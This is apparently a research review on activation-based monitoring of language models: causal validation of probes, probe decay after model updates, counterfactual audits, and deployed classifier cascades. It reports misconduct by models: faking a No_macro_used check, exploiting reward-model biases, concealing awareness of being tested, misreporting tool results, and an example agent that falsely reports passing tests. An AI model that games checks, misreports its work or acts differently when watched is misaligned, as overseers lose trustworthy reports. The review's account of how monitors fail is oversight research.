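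Whether compensation counts as an error depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer who plans to delete a component needs to know the result after the rest of the model has adjusted, so the measurement should include compensation. But the same measurement may greatly underestimate what the component contributes in the unedited model.

If the objection is right and an edit was misleading, the signal's effect is still unknown, because a probe's accuracy isn't evidence about causes. The remedy is a better intervention, such as testing edits of several strengths against random edits of the same size.

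### Evidence from small models and short tasks

Edits failed to produce the expected effects with both weak and strong probes. Liu's probe for overthinking had an AUROC of 0.67, while Xun's probes had AUROCs of at least 0.99, so a high AUROC didn't guarantee that steering would work. Edits to some other signals, including refusal, sentiment and truthfulness, did have the expected effects. None of the researchers drew a random sample of the signals that deployed monitors use, so their results don't show how often a signal that predicts a behavior well also causes it.

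The experiments also shared several gaps. Apart from the mixture-of-experts models, none of the networks had more than 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model isn't a language model. Most tasks had one short correct answer, such as a country, a verdict or a completed puzzle. No study tested an agent that works for hours, reads the results of its own actions and can reconsider an earlier mistake. The effects of an edit at one position might fade or accumulate over such a long run.

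Larger models could differ from smaller ones in either direction. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, McKenzie and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916 for the same probe on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters. Reading was thus somewhat easier in the larger models, but these figures don't measure steering. Xun found no sign that the delay between readability and causal influence shrank in larger Pythia models, but the measurements were about eight times noisier in the largest model than in the smallest.

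A more capable model might also act on more of the information it holds. The version of Qwen in the triage study failed to recommend urgent action for 27% of the hazards, even under the refined scoring. If a stronger model missed far fewer, its answers would agree more closely with the probe, whether or not they depended on the direction that the probe reads.

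## Offline causal tests: what they add to a monitor that later only watches

Developers who have a model's weights can run interventions on a private copy before release, then deploy a monitor that only reads activations. The interventions provide causal evidence that could never be obtained from the monitor's logs alone. How useful that evidence is after deployment depends on what the developers measured and whether the model and its traffic still resemble the ones they tested.

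### From a candidate signal to a frozen monitor

The procedure has five steps:

1. *Choose a candidate.* Fit a probe or pick an SAE latent using labelled texts. Gradients can help to shorten the list.
2. *Intervene on a copy.* Delete the signal's direction, steer along it at several strengths, and measure how often the behaviour occurs. Repeat this with random directions of the same size.
3. *Keep what passes.* A signal passes if editing it changes the behaviour in the expected direction, and by more than random edits do.
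4. *Freeze the monitor.* Fix the layer, the probe's weights and the alarm threshold.
5. *Recheck after each model update.* Test both the monitor's accuracy and the effect of the edit.

The second step produces an average, which Asiaee (2026) writes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* as θ = E[Y(X, I)]. X is a prompt drawn from a stated distribution, I is an edit drawn from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the original behaviour that an ablation removes. Changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, a test that swaps each of several internal variables with probability 0.5 measures the effect of much more severe edits than the same test at 0.1.

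A standard bound requires at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs to estimate θ to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is 738 runs for a margin of 5 percentage points and 4,612 for a margin of 2. The bound holds only if the developer fixes the number of runs in advance. A developer who checks the results every hundred runs and stops when they look good needs a wider interval. Asiaee provides intervals that stay valid however often the developer checks.

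### Detecting, steering and silencing

A direction that passes one kind of test can fail another. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a forum post from April 2026, separates three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering against it, and *silencing* it by ablating the direction. Steering tests whether a push along the direction can change the behaviour, and it succeeds if the behaviour becomes steadily rarer as the push grows. Silencing tests whether the model depends on the direction in ordinary runs, and it succeeds if the behaviour becomes rarer after the ablation.

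The author found directions for refusal and sycophancy in two ways, by taking the difference between the two classes' average activations and by logistic regression. Every direction could steer, but deleting them gave mixed results:

| Model and behaviour | Difference of averages | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Silenced | Silenced |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 points | Silenced |
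| Llama-3, sycophancy | Silenced | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Not silenced | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The author reports detection AUROCs of at least 0.91 but also lists 0.49 for the difference-of-averages direction on Mistral. That direction did no better than chance at detection, so its failure to suppress refusal isn't an example of an accurate detector that lacks a causal role. The failures on Gemma-2 and on sycophancy are better examples.

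The proposed explanation for the averages method's failures is a confounder. Suppose refusal in later layers depends on h₁, while h₂ tracks how formal the wording is, which varies widely across prompts. Harmful requests in the training examples also happen to be more formal, so the class averages differ by (1, 2). Deleting that direction from a casually worded harmful request with activation (1, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.4), so four fifths of the refusal signal remains.

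To correct for this, the author finds the direction along which examples of the same class vary most, here (0, 1), and removes it before taking the difference of averages. The corrected direction is (1, 0), and deleting it removes all of h₁. The cosine similarity between the original and corrected directions is 0.45, and a value this low suggests that the original direction mostly reflected the confounder.

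The paper turns this into a protocol. The developer tests the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80, and the corrected one otherwise. The developer deletes the chosen direction at every token and calculates a 95% interval for the change in the behaviour's rate. If the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero, the developer accepts the direction as a causal handle. Otherwise, the protocol raises an alarm. On Gemma-2, the cosine was 0.54, and the correction turned the 3-point rise in refusals into a 17-point fall. Across 22 combinations, the protocol found all 17 handles that existed and raised an alarm in the other 5.

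That perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks because the author chose the 0.80 threshold using the same 22 cases. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.92 would have led to the same choices. The cosine only selects which direction to test, and the ablation still has to establish whether that direction works. The author acknowledges that an alarm may be false if other components compensate for the deletion. The protocol doesn't include random deletions for comparison, so some of a successful result could come from general disruption. The work is by one author and covers two behaviours. The author counts four model families, but only Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral appear by name in the main results.

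### A reader built from average effects

The protocol tests a direction after someone has found it. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, uses causal effects to define its directions in the first place. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would alter the final layer's activations at the same and later positions. They averaged these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

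J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and J_ℓ is a matrix of average slopes. To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result and applies the model's final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The output is a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model say now or later. Calculating J_ℓ requires the weights, but afterwards a passive monitor needs only the matrix and the final step to read activations.

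Older lenses lack this causal basis. The tuned lens also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to match the model's eventual output, which is a correlational goal. Gurnee and colleagues found that on problems with unspoken intermediate steps, it tends to show the answer instead of those steps.

They also tested the lens directions by intervening on them. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before the model gave that answer. After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

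A further test split each concept's activation pattern into a part made of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%.

A reading from the lens reflects an activation's average effect across contexts, which can differ from its effect in the current run. Suppose raising an activation by one unit raises a word's score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average slope is 1, so an activation of 2 adds 2 to the lens's score for that word, but its first-order effect in any given run is either 6 or −2. Real effects also depend on context. When the researchers added the "lightning" direction to a user's message, the model reported lightning when asked about an implanted thought, but did not say the word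 earlier in its reply.

The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When a passage called for an adjective, the model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" appeared in the readings only when the researchers asked about the part of speech. A word's absence from the readings therefore doesn't prove that the model is not using the concept. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

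### Carrying an offline effect into use

Statisticians use the term *transport* for applying an effect measured in one population to another. For a monitored signal, transport requires the deployed model to have the same weights as the tested copy, the traffic to resemble the test prompts, and the edit to have the same effect on each kind of prompt.

Suppose deleting a direction lowers refusals by 60 percentage points on openly harmful requests and by 10 points on disguised ones. If 80% of the test prompts are openly harmful and the rest are disguised, the average effect is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 points. If 20% of the harmful requests in real traffic are open, the average effect is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 points. The developer can calculate this corrected average without new interventions by counting the two kinds of request in the logs. The correction fails if traffic includes a third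 kind that nobody tested, or if the effect on disguised requests differs in long conversations.

The operator can confirm the model version from the serving software and compare the traffic with the test prompts. But they can't tell from the monitor's records whether the effect measured offline has stayed the same, because nobody edits the activations during use.

Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The finding comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, as quoted in the forum post. These changes made it hard to attribute new behaviour simply to features becoming more or less active. For example, suppose an output equals 2h before an update and 0.5h after it, where h is a feature's activation. If h rises from 1 to 3, the output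 still falls from 2 to 1.5.

In the same system card, Anthropic looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests as tests, and found them in 7.6% of the audit turns it analysed. The model did not put most of this recognition into words. To learn whether such recognition affects behaviour, researchers suppressed three related directions. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly as cooperation with misuse, while suppressing random directions generally had smaller or insignificant effects. But they ran this experiment on an early version of the model, with slightly different test scenarios. Applying the result to the released model assumes that the effect survived the rest of training.

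Other readings in the card were not tested causally. In one case, the model was asked to complete a task without macros, but it used them anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True. Written descriptions of its activations mentioned a trick to get past automated checks. Anthropic notes that it did not test whether this apparent awareness of a grader affected the model's output.

### Stale readings after an update

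Updating a model can make the monitor's reading less accurate as well as change the signal's effect. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models, and tested the unchanged probes in 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8 to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43 to 54% of cases, and in about 14% AUROC ended below 0.70. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases among probes for private information and 8% among probes for refusal.

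The distinction could usually still be read from the updated model, but along a different direction. In 42 of the cases, Duan fitted a new probe to the updated model, and it typically recovered 98% of the lost performance.

Other studies also suggest that the damage depends on the update and the monitor. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after a small Qwen model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), however, found that safety probes kept similar accuracy on the instruction-tuned and distilled successors of four base models. The angle between the old and new models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked, so developers need to measure accuracy directly.

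A probe can also fail as an alarm even if its AUROC stays the same. If a model update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of prompts, and therefore the AUROC, doesn't change, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same probes and thresholds on updated models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

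The one large fall is more dangerous because a check based on AUROC would have missed it. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, but the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Some repairs take little effort. Shire and Kim recalculated the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which restored the intended false-alarm rate in all nine tests where they report the result. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated model's activations back to the old ones, and counted all 111 stale cases as repaired. Recovering half the lost AUROC was enough to count, which is a lenient standard, though privacy probes returned almost to their original level. But a map can restore the ranking that AUROC measures and still leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tested two versions of such a map,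 and one left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests.

Training a model against its own monitor can lower a frozen probe's score without stopping the unwanted behaviour, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) explains. The study therefore also tested probes refitted as the model changed.

All these studies measure whether a probe still detects its target, not whether the target still affects behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probe directions for recognising a test had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 across three post-training stages of the Olmo models, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 between those stages and the base model. Even a direction this stable could affect behaviour differently at each stage. A refitted probe may also be accurate but use a new direction that nobody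 has ablated. A developer who wants to keep a causal claim after updating a model therefore has to repeat the intervention as well as the accuracy test.

### Whether causal selection improves detection

An offline test helps a developer explain an alarm better, because they can say what happened on average when they edited the signal. It doesn't necessarily improve detection. In the forum post, directions could still be used to detect a behaviour even when editing them didn't suppress it.

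Using causal tests to choose which activations to monitor could help when the inputs change. Suppose a model's answers depend on activation h₁, while h₂ only correlates with h₁ in the training data. Probes on either activation do equally well at first, but if h₁ and h₂ stop correlating on new prompts, only the probe on h₁ keeps working.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. The five tasks included judging whether a price fell within a range, recalling facts and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers first located internal variables that the model used, by copying parts of activations between prompts and checking that the answers changed as expected. They then compared predictors in ten settings with altered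 prompts, for example with typing errors, another language or a different currency. Averaging their reported AUROCs over the ten settings gives:

| Predictor that only reads the run | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first output tokens | 0.72 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.71 |
| Probe on activations outside the causal variables | 0.68 |
| Probe on the causal variables | 0.78 |
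| Closeness to a typical value of the causal variable | 0.75 |

The fairest comparison is between the last-token probe and the causal-variable probe, because both learn from the same labels. On familiar prompts, both had an AUROC of 0.955 on the price task and 0.895 on factual recall. When the language of the recall prompts changed, the last-token probe fell to 0.81, while the causal-variable probe scored 0.91. A test on familiar prompts would have missed this difference. On the multiple-choice and instruction-following tasks, the two probes performed almost identically even after the prompts changed.

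The best method improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines and came first in eight of the ten settings, but it intervenes at runtime. It copies the causal variable from the new prompt into extra runs on prompts that the model is known to answer correctly, and checks whether those runs then produce the expected answer. This leaves the user's own run unchanged, but the operator must be able to edit activations and must run the model several more times for each prompt.

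Some early-layer activations strongly affected the answers but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computed them equally well whether or not its final answer was correct. Selecting activations by their causal role also requires at least a partial account of how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues predicted correctness rather than deception or sabotage, so their results support causal selection only for predicting correctness under changed inputs, mostly in one model.

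Keeping only causal signals could make a monitor worse at some tasks. The probe in the medical triage study caught more hazards than the model's replies did. If the model made little use of the information the probe read, an ablation test would have rejected the probe, even though a monitor could have used it to flag the hazards the model missed.

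## Counterfactual tests: can activation readers say what would have changed a behaviour?

An offline intervention shows how a behaviour changes on average, but someone investigating an incident wants to know whether the model would have acted differently on that occasion if one thing had been different. This is a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense. For example, if a coding agent reports that its tests passed when they failed, and its instructions mentioned a deadline, the investigator wants to know whether it would have reported honestly without the deadline.

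Deleting the deadline and running the model again is an intervention on the input. It requires only permission to send prompts, and because a user could have typed the edited prompt, it avoids the unnatural internal states that activation edits can create. But an investigator may have only logs, or may suspect a cause that no single phrase controls, such as the model's belief that the task was a test. In those cases, the recorded activations are an obvious place to look.

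### Three tools that describe activations

An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. It is trained on questions about conversations with known content, on classification tasks, and on predicting the text before or after a stretch of activations. In a demonstration from *Activation Oracles*, a model hinted at the secret word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle recovered the word. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can also score well by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. An oracle that did this would add nothing for someone who already has the transcript.

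Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a *natural-language autoencoder* from two copies of the model under study, one to describe activations and one to reconstruct them from the descriptions. They first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to closer reconstructions. The autoencoder isn't asked a question, so the wording of one can't suggest an answer. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

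An SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations, but its output is a list of active latents. A person or a language model labels each latent based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

All three tools work from activations the model has already computed. None runs the model again under different conditions, and their standard training doesn't reward correct answers about what a different prompt would have produced. An investigator can ask an oracle about this, but the reply is a prediction.

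### The CHIVE evaluation

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested how much these tools improve such predictions. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviours in ordinary use and measures what changes them:

1. The model under study answers 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
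2. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question that detects each one.
3. Opus 4.6 investigates each behaviour with roughly 10 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and another model applies the same yes-or-no question to all of them.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation, and the researchers keep the best-supported investigations.

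In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma misstated it in 1 of 30, so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because they came from edits the investigator had thought worth trying. The researchers removed claims with vague mechanisms, results they couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

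Claude Opus 4.8 then acted as the predictor. It received a transcript, the behaviour and its original rate, and a description of the edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one tool. Depending on the tool, each call let it ask the oracle one question about a chosen stretch of text, or see autoencoder descriptions or the 15 most active SAE latents at up to 32 token positions. It could not edit prompts or activations, which would have let it run something close to the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

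The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The AUROCs were:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Changing the limit from 2 to 10 calls, or from 16 to 64 positions per call, made no detectable difference. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

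### Why the descriptions did not help

The predictor did use the tools, changing its answer on 8 to 16% of claims, but these reversals introduced about as many errors as they corrected. With the autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. The descriptions mostly made the predictor more likely to predict no effect.

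Some descriptions were informative. In one case, Gemma had explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the predictor had to judge whether Gemma would give the same explanation without the surrounding code. The descriptions repeated the optimisation idea and never mentioned decompilers, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association.

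Other descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

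Descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit causal statement for 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

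The evaluation favours transcript readers because every cause in it was a feature of the prompt, and so appeared in the transcript. A tool that reveals unspoken beliefs has less to contribute here than in an investigation where such a belief is the suspected cause. The behaviours were also fairly simple, and nobody knows how well any reader could do without running the edits. The result is therefore strong evidence against using these tools to find causes in the prompt, but weaker evidence about how well they reveal hidden beliefs.

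### Training on measured outcomes

A reader might do better if its training included the results of interventions. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. On new investigations, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. In a separate comparison, a different model trained on the same claims predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself did. The training therefore seems to have taught general facts about how the target behaves, and there is no sign that the target benefited from access to its own internals.

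*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a benefit from internal access on a different task. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role, which shares the assistant's weights and activations. In one training task, the observer had to say how an edited prompt would change the assistant's behaviour. On five tests, such as detecting when the assistant had shifted an ethical judgement towards the user's view, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an external model reading transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

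Two larger models trained on the same examples, but without the assistant's weights, scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that shared weights helped. But both did worse than the external monitor, which had no such training, so they may have learned the task badly. The tests were mostly about whether a behaviour had occurred, so the observer's high scores don't show that it could identify which edit would have prevented it.

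### Revealing a belief and showing that it mattered

The autoencoder did help in a different kind of audit. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about these biases. Auditors with the autoencoder but no training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

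In successful audits, the descriptions mentioned known reward-model biases even when the conversation was about an ordinary subject such as recipes. Narrow training often leaves this kind of out-of-place content in the activations, according to Karvonen and colleagues, and an auditor can notice it without inferring its cause. A naturally occurring behaviour usually depends on something in the current prompt, so its cause doesn't look out of place. The choice of layer also mattered in the audit, since autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

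Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion of being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed suspicion, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The share of transcripts showing suspicion was 26% on a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

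Steering the model towards a direction for "being tested" made these readings more common in six evaluations, and steering away made them less common. This is good evidence that the readings track something like suspicion. The percentages mean little, because describing more than 50 tokens per transcript would have produced more positive results.

None of this shows that suspicion changed what the model did. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down, but it didn't. A description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That description could come from a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, or from one that would never blackmail anyone. To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove the suspicion and see whether the model still declined.

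The researchers ran this kind of experiment in a simpler case. Opus 4.6 was supposed to give a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference at one token, as with the couplet. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction did. The descriptions suggested that the reward information affected the answer, and the steering result is evidence that it did. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

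The timing of a reading can count against an explanation. In one case, a calculator tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A plan could still have existed at a layer that the autoencoder didn't read.

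In a blog post about the CHIVE results, Karvonen and colleagues note that statements about beliefs often imply a counterfactual. For example, an Anthropic report on one model's safety tests found that the model viewed getting around its permissions as legitimate. This finding is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it viewed getting around them as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on activation readers as suggestive until someone tests them by editing the prompt or the activations.

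They also question how much the autoencoder adds as a source of hypotheses. They gave two older Claude models short descriptions of four behaviours from the autoencoder research, without the causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

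### How much experiments reveal about one case

Even a perfect experiment on the prompt may not settle what happened on one occasion. Suppose the coding agent misreports its results in 70% of runs with the deadline and 40% of runs without it, and that the investigator assigned the deadline at random. The average effect is 30 percentage points, but several mixtures of runs would produce these rates:

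| What happens in the run | Smallest effect of the deadline | Largest effect of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Misreports only with the deadline | 30% | 60% |
| Misreports either way | 40% | 10% |
| Misreports only without the deadline | 0% | 30% |
| Reports honestly either way | 30% | 0% |

Both columns give a misreporting rate of 70% with the deadline and 40% without it. The deadline is therefore both necessary and sufficient for misreporting in between 30% and 60% of runs. More runs would make the 70% and 40% more precise but wouldn't narrow this range, because no run shows what the agent would have done under the other condition.

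Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove the general bounds. If the outcome has probability p₁ with the factor and p₀ without it, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share in which the factor is necessary and sufficient ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The investigator already knows that the deadline was present and that the agent misreported. Dividing the bounds by p₁ puts the probability that the deadline was necessary in such a case between 0.30/0.70 = 43% and 0.60/0.70 = 86%. If the factor more than doubles the rate of the outcome, this probability must exceed 50%. Courts have often used that threshold when deciding whether an exposure caused a person's illness.

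The probability is exactly 43% if the deadline never prevents misreporting. That assumption needs support because a deadline might make an agent careless in some runs and more careful in others. If the effect is large, the assumption can be almost unnecessary. In the randomNum case, the error rate fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. If those rates are exact, the parameter names were necessary in at least 96% of the answers that contained the error, even without the assumption.

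Passive records alone put no limits on the probability of necessity when hidden confounders are possible, but they can sharpen an experiment. Suppose that half of ordinary runs include a deadline, and that the agent misreports in 90% of those and 30% of the others. An experiment on the same population again finds rates of 70% and 40%. Out of 100 ordinary runs:

- 50 have a deadline, and the agent misreports in 45 of them.
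- If nobody had a deadline, the agent would misreport in 40 of the 100 runs. The 50 runs that already lack one account for 15 of these, so the other 25 come from the deadline group.
- The other 25 runs in the deadline group would become honest. At most 5 of them were honest already, so between 20 and 25 are runs in which the agent misreported.

The deadline was therefore necessary in 20 to 25 of the 45 misreported cases (44% to 56%). Neither the experiment nor the log alone could have given such a narrow range for ordinary runs.

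### How many caused cases a monitor catches

The same uncertainty affects tests of monitors. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs that something added to the prompt influenced its answer. They wanted to measure how often a monitor catches outcomes that the addition caused. An evaluator can't measure this directly, because some outcomes seen with the addition would have occurred without it.

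Let T be the share of outcomes that the monitor flags when the addition is present, and let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, the smallest possible share of those outcomes that the addition caused. The monitor's recall on caused outcomes then lies between max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) and min(1, T/R).

In the deadline example, R is 0.43. A monitor that flags 80% of the misreported cases catches between 53% and 100% of those the deadline caused. If it flags half, its recall could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because the flagged cases might all be ones in which the agent would have misreported anyway. When the outcome never occurs without the addition, both bounds equal T. The bounds depend only on the rates of outcomes and flags, so they apply equally to a monitor that reads activations.

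An earlier measure of monitor performance used only the upper bound, and the choice of bound affected one of Fu and colleagues' own results. When they trained a small model to make its reasoning easier to monitor, its score on logic problems with a suggested answer rose by 12 points under the upper bound but fell by 6 under the lower one.

### Replaying a run with the same random draws

An investigator can sometimes replace these bounds with a definite answer. With the weights and the run's recorded random draws, they can repeat the run once with an edit and see what would have happened on that occasion.

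The investigator also has to know how the software turned random numbers into tokens, as Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, explain. Suppose that the agent's decision comes down to one token, and that the software draws a number u between 0 and 1. Two sampling rules give identical probabilities:

- *Fixed order.* The software chooses misreporting if u is below its probability, which is 0.7 with the deadline and 0.4 without. Removing the deadline prevents misreporting when u is between 0.4 and 0.7, or in 30% of runs.
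- *Most likely option first.* With the deadline, the software chooses misreporting if u is below 0.7. Without it, honesty is more likely, so the software chooses honesty if u is below 0.6. Removing the deadline prevents misreporting whenever u is below 0.6, or in 60% of runs.

These are the two ends of the range in the deadline example. If the log shows u = 0.2, the agent would still have misreported without the deadline under the fixed order, but not under the other rule. The answer for a single case thus depends partly on an engineering choice that does not affect the model's ordinary behaviour.

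Chatzi and colleagues use a rule that adds a separate random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. With this rule, an edit changes the chosen token only if some other token becomes more likely relative to it. The operator has to store the random-number generator's state at every token, which takes little space, because reusing the original seed is not enough when the edited text has a different length. If nobody stored the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for inferring numbers that fit the observed text under this kind of rule. Many sets of numbers may fit, so the method produces a range of possible alternatives.

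Before relying on a replay, the investigator should check that an unedited replay reproduces the original output. Small numerical differences in the forward pass changed Opus 4.6's answers in the odd-number experiment.

For agents, the investigator must also restore the files, websites and other services that the agent used. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that a text log is not enough to do this when the environment has hidden state, actions are irreversible or outside services change. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples a step many times and measures how the failure rate changes. This estimates the step's average effect, so the bounds still apply to the original incident.

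## Deployed monitors: what operating records show and leave out

An investigator can replay a run only after someone has noticed that it went wrong. In a service with millions of users, automated monitors flag many of these runs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described systems that use activation probes for the first screening. These systems record far more about the cases that raised alarms than about the rest.

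### Anthropic: a probe in front of a classifier

Anthropic's system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the version that guards the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The system then combines their raw scores:

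final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a refusal threshold of 0, the answer would continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore made the training error count most at the positions where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't set off an alarm.

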